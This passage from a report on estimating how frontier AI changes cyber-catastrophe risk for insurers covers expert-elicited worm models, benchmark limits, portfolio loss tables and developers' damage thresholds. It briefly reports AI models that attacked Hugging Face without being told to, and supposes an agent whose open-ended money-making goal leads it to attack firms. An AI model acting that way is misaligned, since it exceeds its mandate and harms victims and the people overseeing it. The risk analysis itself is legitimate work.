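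Respondents also estimated the overall risk directly, in case the model had the wrong structure. With the assumed advance, the median probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. The median expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. That implies at least $2 billion a year without the advance ($10 billion divided by five). WannaCry and NotPetya together cost less than $1 billion a year when averaged over 2009–2023. The higher figure could still be reasonable, because expected damage should include rare disasters that have not happened yet.

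The median respondent expected that safeguards on the models and a four-month head start for defenders would each reduce the risk. Respondents disagreed widely about how much either would help.

### An insurance scenario inside an AI estimate

Halstead and Righetti, not the respondents, estimated the damage used in the model. Their range for a present-day worm is $10 billion to about $150 billion. One of their four methods for estimating worst-case damage used Lloyd's Bashe scenarios, and the top of their range is close to the middle Bashe variant's $159 billion.

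This estimate of AI risk therefore already includes an insurance scenario, along with any errors in it. For example, without the doubtful knock-on losses in Bashe, a $150 billion worm would cost about $104 billion, and the upper estimate of what AI adds would also fall by 31%. An insurer that checked its own worm scenario against GovAI's figures would be comparing Bashe partly with itself.

### Attacks that need more than skill

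The worm model works because one difficult task holds attackers back. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* describes a case without such a task. To cause $100 billion of damage, attackers would have to cut off power to around 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times more disruption than any cyberattack on a power grid has caused.

GovAI examined two ways to do this: physically damaging critical equipment, and setting off a cascading blackout and then keeping the power off. In both cases, attackers would need many different skills and have to coordinate attacks on dozens or hundreds of targets. Lack of this operational capacity limits them more than any single technical problem. The most capable states may already have it, but the prospect of retaliation gives them a strong reason not to use it outside a war.

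GovAI concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly safeguards specifically against it. An AI that let unskilled attackers carry out such an attack would probably create worse dangers in other areas first. Attacks costing $10 billion look considerably easier, so they may be a more useful threshold.

This is a problem for models that rely on benchmarks. In the large-utility model by Murray and colleagues, about a million customers lose power. The simulated experts expected late-2025 AI to give little help with the sophisticated exploits needed, but expected considerably more from an AI that could solve every benchmark task. But the benchmarks test whether an AI can solve separate technical problems, not whether it can run a campaign against hundreds of targets. A high score could therefore suggest a large increase in the risk of a national blackout even if attackers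 still lacked the capacity to cause one. AI agents might eventually provide that capacity, but measuring this would need a different test.

### How errors build up

With so few respondents, one person can change the result. Suppose four experts put the chance that a leading state would be willing to release a worm at 5%, 10%, 60% and 80%. The median is 35%. If the third expert says 20% instead, the median drops to 15%.

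More respondents would not remove errors that they all share. If a model multiplies ten factors and each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, the size of the total error depends on how the separate errors are related:

| Relation between the ten errors | Typical error in the total |
|---|---|
| Independent | Factor of 3.6 |
| Correlation of 0.3 | Factor of 12 |
| All in the same direction | Factor of 58 |

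Murray and colleagues partly address this. They ask experts for the probability of success at each stage given success at the previous one, so the model does not have to assume that the stages are independent. Their simulation also takes the estimates for all factors from one expert at a time, which preserves a cautious expert's tendency to give low estimates throughout. Neither method helps if all nine experts misunderstand what a benchmark score means for real attacks.

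The experts' stated uncertainty may not be reliable either. An expert who disagrees with the rest of the group should usually give a wider range. Across the nine experts, the correlation between distance from the group's average and the width of the range varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so some hardly widened their ranges when they disagreed. In one case, an expert gave a figure only a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it.

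Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, accept that combining many uncertain estimates makes it hard to be confident in the total, but argue that ranges and simulation still allow conclusions with high confidence. This goes too far, because a simulation includes only the doubts that experts express, and they may have too few. The paper's better proposal is that modellers should review a model if it predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears. Coalition's claims total, which was flat up to the end of 2025, would already count against a tenfold rise in ordinary attacks. Smaller errors would be harder to detect, especially since the nine models assume that every attacker has full access to AI and that defenders do not respond.

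The nine models estimate the average annual loss and how uncertain that average is. Readers can also mistake that uncertainty for the chance of a loss in a given year. An attack with a 1% annual chance of costing $200 billion has an average annual loss of $2 billion. Someone could be 90% sure that this average exceeds $1 billion, and the chance of any loss next year would still be only 1%. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method handles such rare, extreme losses poorly, and suggest modelling them separately.

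### Benchmarks and forecasts that age

A benchmark stops being informative once AI can solve all of it. In the nine models, an AI that can just manage the hardest task gets the same estimate as one that is far better, so the estimates stop rising even if the risk continues to grow. The benchmarks also leave out important skills. Neither tests the ability to deceive people, although phishing had the largest rise of all nine attacks with late-2025 AI.

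Even translating a score into a level of ability requires a dubious assumption. The best BountyBench result that the researchers used came from an AI that had solved five of 47 tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st counting from the easiest. They added up these ranks and treated the AI as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those 14, and the estimate left out the three much harder tasks it had solved. Murray and colleagues call the procedure imperfect and recommend using several benchmarks for each factor.

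They defend the general approach by arguing that the alternatives are worse. A controlled trial cannot include a spy agency attacking a defence contractor, and no trial can test an AI that does not exist yet. Halstead and Righetti add that unquantified judgements can be just as biased, and that numbers at least make it possible to see where people disagree. Both replies are reasonable, and a purely verbal assessment could easily have hidden the disagreement over states' willingness to release worms. These are good reasons to publish the estimates, but not evidence that they are accurate.

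Forecasts of when AI will reach a given ability can be checked sooner than forecasts of rare attacks. In the worm survey, the median superforecaster expected the assumed advance in 2029 and the median expert in 2031. Both answers predate Claude Mythos, and Halstead and Righetti now call them conservative. Halstead and Righetti do not think AI has reached the threshold, because nobody had publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards when they wrote. But they find it hard to rule out that a freely available model as capable as Mythos would reach it. AISI's estimate of how far freely available models lag behind the best closed ones implies that such a model could have appeared by November 2026, at least two years before the earlier forecast.

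The damage estimates do not depend on these dates, because respondents assumed that AI already had the ability. A planner estimating the risk for a particular year also has to include the chance that AI has the ability by then. A planner who put that chance at 10% for 2026 would have counted only a tenth of the added damage. If AI gained the ability that year, the estimate of added damage would have been ten times too low, even if every other estimate in the model was right.

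## Applying insurance methods to AI uplift, step by step

Expert-judgement models express AI's effect as an increase in expected loss. AI can affect losses in an average year and a very bad year differently, so an insurer that multiplied all its own loss estimates by the same factor would usually get the wrong results.

### The portfolio with AI uplift

The example insurer has 10,000 clients, who average 0.008 independent losses each per year. It also faces a 1% annual chance of a shock that hits 20% of its clients. Every loss costs $1 million. In the table, AI changes one factor at a time.

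| Change | Average annual loss | Annual chance of losing $1 billion or more | 1-in-200-year loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | 1% | $2.08 billion |
| Independent rate doubles | $180 million | 1% | $2.16 billion |
| Shock's probability doubles | $120 million | 2% | $2.09 billion |
| Shock's footprint doubles | $120 million | 1% | $4.08 billion |
| Cost of every loss doubles | $200 million | 1% | $4.16 billion |
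| Independent rate falls by a quarter, shock's probability doubles | $100 million | 2% | $2.07 billion |

Doubling the independent rate raises the average annual loss by 80% but the 1-in-200-year loss by only 4%. The insurer would notice within a year, because it would pay about 160 claims instead of 80, and could then raise its prices.

Doubling the shock's probability adds only 20% to the average loss. The 1-in-200-year loss hardly changes, because the shock was already more likely than 1 in 200. An insurer that sets its capital by this measure would hold about the same amount as before, although it would be twice as likely to need it. The 1-in-75-year loss, by contrast, rises from about $105 million to $2.08 billion.

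In the last row, attackers who used to break into firms one at a time now use AI to hit many firms through one product. The average loss stays the same, but in most years the insurer pays 60 claims instead of 80. It may conclude that the risk has fallen, even though a billion-dollar year has become twice as likely.

A single uplift multiplier therefore cannot describe the risk. The average loss would rise by 20% if independent losses rose by a quarter, if the shock became twice as likely, or if it hit twice as many firms. The 1-in-200-year loss would be about $2.1 billion in the first two cases and $4.08 billion in the third, whereas multiplying the original figure by 1.2 gives $2.5 billion in all three.

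The same problem affects elicited estimates. In the survey by Halstead and Righetti, AI roughly tripled the median estimate of the probability of a $10 billion worm attack. If AI tripled the probability of the shock in this portfolio, the average loss would rise by 40%, but the 1-in-50-year loss would rise from about $101 million to $2.08 billion.

### Which parameters have a baseline

An insurer that wants to replace the single multiplier has to estimate AI's effect on each parameter separately.

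| Parameter | Baseline from insurance | How AI could change it | What could measure the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | None | More people become able to attack | AI developers' misuse records, criminal forums |
| Attempts per attacker | None | Automation allows more attempts | Security companies' logs of blocked attacks |
| Success rate | Expert estimates | Better attacks or better defences | Test attacks on a sample of clients |
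| Footprint | Market shares and a few past events | Attacks arrive before firms install patches | Time from patch to first attack, compared with patching speed |
| Downtime | Good for single victims, poor for mass events | Longer queues for help, or faster recovery | Hours down and time spent waiting for help |
| Cost per firm | Good for ordinary losses | Larger demands, or smaller victims | Costs at firms of the same size |
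| Dependence between events | Very little | Attackers find the same flaws, and clients share AI providers | Maps of clients' technology, causes of claims |

Insurers know the product of the first three parameters much better than they know any one of them. Claims show how many attacks succeeded, but failed attempts produce no claims, and a claim seldom identifies the attacker. If attempts doubled and the success rate halved, the number of claims would stay the same, but the risk would have changed because the success rate might not stay low.

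A case from early 2026 shows why it helps to count attackers and attempts separately. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a CyberCube report by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, describes an unsophisticated criminal who used AI tools to compromise more than 600 Fortinet security devices in at least 55 countries. The attacker relied on weak passwords and exploited no flaws in the devices. AI increased the number of attempts one person could make. An insurer covering many of the victims might have recorded their claims as unrelated, because the firms were far apart and shared no faulty software.

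AI could also add attackers who do not think of themselves as attackers. CyberCube gives the example of someone who tells an AI agent to make $1 million within 48 hours and sets no limits on how.

The success rate is the easiest of the three to measure by experiment. An insurer could hire professional testers to try to break into a random sample of consenting clients, and let half of the testers use AI. If testers succeeded 20% of the time without AI and 30% with it, about 300 clients in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. This would measure uplift against defenders at real firms, which neither claims data nor simulated networks can do. But professional testers are more skilled than many criminals, so the result might not apply to beginners.

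### Footprint and dependence

A product's market share limits how much of the market an attack through it can reach. Another CyberCube report, *Reducing Cyber Catastrophe Risk* (Asiedu, Fullam and colleagues), puts Amazon Web Services at 31% of the global cloud market and Windows at 72% of desktop operating systems. Amazon's largest cloud region has 5.5% of the cloud market. By comparison, Florida accounts for 10.8% of American homeowners' insurance premiums, and its hurricanes are the largest natural catastrophe risk that insurers face.

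Actual footprints are usually far below the ceiling. Guy Carpenter estimated that the CrowdStrike outage hit fewer than 1% of insured companies. AI is unlikely to change the market share of Windows soon, but it could help attackers reach more of the firms that use Windows. Laux and colleagues expect the ceiling to rise for some software, because developers who write code with AI will tend to use the same libraries.

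Dependence between events has the weakest baseline, and a change in it can be expensive even if every separate risk stays the same. Asiedu and colleagues define the benefit of diversification as

1 − (1-in-200-year loss of the combined portfolio) / (sum of the separate 1-in-200-year losses)

Combining clients that use only Amazon's cloud with clients that use only Microsoft's gave a benefit of 37%. If each group has a 1-in-200-year loss of $100 million, the loss for the two together is $126 million instead of $200 million. If AI let attackers hit both providers in one campaign, the combined figure could rise towards $200 million, even if neither provider had become less secure. Spreading clients across countries gave a benefit of only 2%, so an insurer could not make up the difference by expanding abroad.

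AI could create this kind of dependence without any coordination between attackers. Halstead and Righetti note that automation may lead attackers and defenders to find the same flaws, which would help defenders, because they could repair them first. But criminal groups that use the same model may also find the same flaws and attack the same product in the same week. An insurer would then have many claims from one cause.

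AI providers are a new shared dependency. Laux and colleagues describe how Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos, in June 2026. Three days later, all users lost access after the US government intervened, although there had been no cyberattack. The model returned on 1 July with new safeguards. Insurers would struggle to estimate losses from a longer interruption because an outside scan can show that a company uses Claude, but not whether it uses Claude to draft emails or to run its warehouses, and questionnaire answers soon go out of date.

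### Downtime and cost per firm

Ordinary claims give a fair baseline for how long a victim is down when it gets help quickly, but in October 2026 some victims had to wait. If response firms can take 100 cases a month and 120 arrive, then after six months 120 victims are waiting and a new one waits more than a month. Exceeding response capacity by 20% can therefore greatly lengthen downtime, even if each attack does no more damage than before. This violates the collective risk model's assumption that the size of a loss does not depend on the number of losses.

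Waiting periods can magnify the effect on insurers. With a 12-hour waiting period, an outage that grows from three days to six raises the covered time from 2.5 days to 5.5, while one that grows from 13 hours to 26 raises it from one hour to 14. Policy limits reduce the effect for the longest outages.

The average cost per claim can fall even as AI increases total losses. Suppose an insurer has 80 claims of $1 million each, and automated AI attacks add 80 claims of $200,000 each from small firms. The total rises from $80 million to $96 million, but the average falls from $1 million to $600,000. Comparing costs only among firms of similar size would avoid mistaking this lower average for lower risk.

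### Faster attack against faster defence

Defenders can use the same models as attackers, so the net effect of AI depends on which side gains more at each stage. Halstead and Righetti went through the stages for worm attacks:

- Finding flaws could help either side.
- Developing code to exploit them helps attackers.
- Writing patches helps defenders.
- Installing patches is the main delay for defenders, and AI can do less to shorten it.
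- Repairing flaws before software is released helps defenders, but only as new versions replace old ones, which takes roughly 6 to 12 months.

They conclude that new AI abilities would probably raise the risk for between two weeks and three months. The long-run effect is unclear. A major attack might also lead firms to improve their security, as seems to have happened after the worms of the early 2000s.

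The length of the dangerous period depends on how quickly firms install patches, and good recent data are scarce. Between 2008 and 2014, half of users took around 100 days to install a patch. After the Microsoft Exchange attacks of 2021, 80% of servers had the patch within 10 days and more than 92% within 23 days. This was probably faster than usual, because administrators knew that attackers were already exploiting the flaws. Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that 90% of users of popular software now install a patch within two weeks to three months.

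Faster attacks could increase a footprint. Suppose all 10,000 clients run one Exchange server each and patch at that speed. An attack 23 days after the patch could hit at most about 800 of them, or 8%. An attack after 10 days could hit 2,000, which is the 20% footprint in the portfolio. If clients patched the same share of the remaining servers each day during those first 10 days, an attack after one day could hit about 8,500.

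In this example, the exposed share depends on the ratio between the attackers' speed and the defenders'. If attackers need one day instead of ten, clients have to patch ten times faster to keep the footprint at 20%. That would be difficult, because firms test patches before installing them to avoid breaking their own systems. The CrowdStrike outage showed the risk of installing every update immediately.

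How often such periods occur also matters. If a model with substantially better abilities appeared every four months, and each gave attackers an advantage for three months, attackers would have the advantage 75% of the time. If each advantage lasted two weeks, they would have it about 12% of the time. An insurer that sells one-year policies has to cover the losses from that year, even if the balance favors defenders in the long run.

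Patching is only one defence. Asiedu and colleagues used CyberCube's catastrophe model to estimate how much the 1-in-200-year loss would fall if every client improved its security from "Basic" to "Advanced", the second-best of four levels.

| Improvement | Widespread ransomware | Widespread outage | All events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | 40% | None given | 16% |
| Dividing networks into separate parts | 40% | None given | 16% |
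| Backups | 48% | 22% | 37% |
| All three | 80% | 22% | 57% |

If the shock in the portfolio is a ransomware attack and AI doubles the number of clients hit from 2,000 to 4,000, better patching alone would reduce that number to 2,400, which doesn't fully offset the uplift. All three improvements together would reduce it to 800, so defence could outweigh even a large uplift.

This is probably too optimistic. Few portfolios start with every client at the lowest level, and Asiedu and colleagues say that moving a whole portfolio to "Advanced" would take significant effort. The percentages also come from a model, not a real catastrophe. The combined figure of 80% is almost exactly the result of multiplying the three separate effects (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.52 leaves 19% of the loss), as if the defences worked independently, but an attacker who steals an administrator's password may get past several at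 once.

Claims data provide a partial check on how much patching reduces losses. According to Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026), known vulnerabilities caused 25% of the insurer's losses in the second half of 2024 but only 7.0% this year, though they remain the largest technical cause. Faster patching may explain some of the fall, but so might a few large claims in 2024 or growth in other kinds of loss. If 7% is typical, perfect patching of known flaws would now prevent only a small part of ordinary losses. It could matter much more in a catastrophe, where one unpatched flaw may cause thousands of firms to fail at once.

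### What modellers have changed

CyberCube has published the most about adjusting a commercial model for AI. Version 6 of its catastrophe model has a "High" frequency mode, which users can choose when attacks become easier or attackers become less reluctant to cause visible disruption. CyberCube says that both conditions may now hold with Claude Mythos, but it gives no figure for how much the mode raises frequency. The mode can test how sensitive a portfolio is to more frequent attacks, but it does not estimate AI uplift. An insurer worried about larger attack footprints would have to change other settings.

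CyberCube puts the chance of a loss ratio 10 points above plan at 25%, 20 points above at 10%, and 30 points above in the low single digits. The only basis it states is "current model parameterizations". It presented Mythos as a reason to review these assumptions, so the figures predate any such review and do not isolate the effect of AI. The one precedent it gives is the 30-point rise of 2019.

The three figures are close to the 25%, 9% and 2% that a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15 points would give. That distribution cannot be right for much larger losses. It would put a 60-point rise at about once in 30,000 years, but CyberCube's own estimate of the market's 1-in-200-year loss at the time of the CrowdStrike outage was 234% of annual premiums. The figures may be reasonable for ordinary bad years, but they are not a sound basis for estimating catastrophes.

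They also cover a single year. S&P Global's *Soft Market, Hard Reality* describes a scenario in which insurers are slow to correct their prices and lose money for several years, as AI makes attacks cheaper and easier to scale. If bad years were independent, a 10% chance of a 20-point rise would imply a 1% chance of two in a row. A lasting change in what attackers can do would make two in a row much more likely, at least until insurers corrected their prices.

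Insurers and modellers describe AI in two ways, and each requires a different change to a model. The first is that AI multiplies existing risks. CyberCube's *Rise of AI Demands New Approach to Cyber Underwriting* (April 2026) says AI makes attacks faster, larger and better coordinated, and that attackers are exploiting unpatched systems and badly configured logins more quickly. Chubb's *Cyber Claims report* likewise calls AI a multiplier that has not created entirely new categories of claims, though its data predate Claude Mythos. A modeller who accepts this view can keep the existing catalogue of events and change their frequencies and footprints.

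On the other view, AI is also a separate source of loss. Laux and colleagues sort AI events into six families:

1. Legal disputes over how developers built a model, such as copyright claims
2. Wrong or harmful output that a person then acts on
3. Bad decisions that an AI system carries out itself
4. Bad decisions that cause physical harm
5. Attacks that use AI or exploit it
6. Failure or withdrawal of an AI service that many firms depend on

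AI-enabled attacks belong mostly to the fifth family, and outages at AI providers to the sixth. Laux and colleagues put the Hugging Face breach in the third family, because nobody had told the models to attack the company. An insurer that counted only malicious attacks would leave out such events.

The sixth family requires new events in the catalogue. Suppose the insurer adds a 1% chance that an AI provider fails and costs 20% of its clients $1 million each. If this failure is independent of the existing shock, the average loss rises to $120 million and a billion-dollar year becomes about twice as likely, the same effect as doubling the existing shock's probability. Both the 1% and the 20% would be guesses. Laux and colleagues give no probabilities or losses for any of the six families, so insurers can use the framework to check whether they have left out a kind of event, but not yet to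 price one.

### Damage thresholds

AI developers and legislators have started to set thresholds for unacceptable harm. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with this and other laws, includes the same thresholds. Anthropic (2026) has proposed a similar definition for wider use.

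OpenAI's voluntary framework sets a much higher threshold. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the framework. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets no dollar amount, and none of its four capability thresholds is for cyberattacks. The policy leaves legal definitions to separate documents, including the one Anthropic published for SB 53, which covers cyberattacks.

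A threshold for single incidents misses some kinds of uplift. In the portfolio, doubling the independent rate adds $80 million a year, more than any other change except doubling the cost of every loss, but it makes no single event larger. Doubling the shock's probability raises the chance of an incident above $1 billion from 1% to 2%, while doubling its footprint leaves that chance at 1% because the shock already cost $2 billion.

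GovAI points out that companies' frameworks usually focus on single large events, although much of the harm from cybercrime comes from many small ones. The EU's Code of Practice for AI developers may be broader. It lists "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" as a risk to assess, and GovAI thinks this could include AI that scales up many smaller attacks.

Counting all added cybercrime together would require a different amount. The table shows how much yearly cybercrime would have to rise to add a given sum, using GovAI's central baseline and both ends of its 90% interval.

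| Added damage per year | Baseline of $100 billion | Baseline of $500 billion | Baseline of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| $100 billion | 100% | 20% | 10% |
| $200 billion | 200% | 40% | 20% |

A yearly limit of $1 billion would make no sense, since ordinary changes in crime must often exceed 0.2% of the central baseline. "Hundreds of billions" suggests at least $200 billion, or a 40% rise on that baseline. Even a rise of that size might be hard to confirm, because it is much smaller than the uncertainty about today's total.

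Insurance claims could show part of such a rise, but not its cause or the losses of uninsured victims. GovAI suggests also tracking signs such as AI-generated code in malware, criminals' discussions of AI tools, and changes in how many people fraud operations employ. Before anyone can measure the damage, these signs could show that criminals are adopting AI, but estimating dollar losses from them would still require a model.

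Because damage is so hard to observe in time, it makes sense for developers to act on capabilities instead. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from only a general goal. The threshold includes no dollar amount. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached this level. Without waiting for a loss, it paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

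Setting a capability threshold still requires a judgment about damage, because somebody has to decide that the capability justifies the cost of the safeguards. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. OpenAI says it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from cyberattacks, but its three capability tiers for cyberattacks include neither. If outsiders had these estimates, they could check whether the safeguards are worth their cost. For example, a safeguard that cuts the annual chance of a $100 billion attack by 0.1 percentage points reduces expected losses by $100 million a year.

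Halstead and Righetti recommend that developers setting capability thresholds count expected costs over about 6 to 12 months. This fits their view that defenders catch up later, but if new models keep putting attackers ahead again, assessing each release separately could understate the total cost.

The $1 billion threshold is also unclear about which losses count. OpenAI's wording is "property damages or losses", but most of the cost of a cyberattack is often lost income and recovery work. Whether an attack exceeds the threshold could depend on whether those costs are included, much as who paid for Merck's losses depended on the wording of war exclusions.

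Second, incidents of about this size are already common. Johansmeyer counts 24 cyber catastrophes since 1998 that each cost more than $800 million. That is nearly one a year, which implies about a 58% chance of at least one in any year. As more attackers use AI for routine work, many of these incidents will involve it in some way, including some that would have happened anyway. A more useful threshold would limit how much a model may add to the annual probability of a $1 billion incident. An increase from 58% to 63% would be serious, but it would add only about one incident every eight years, so confirming it from incident records would take decades.
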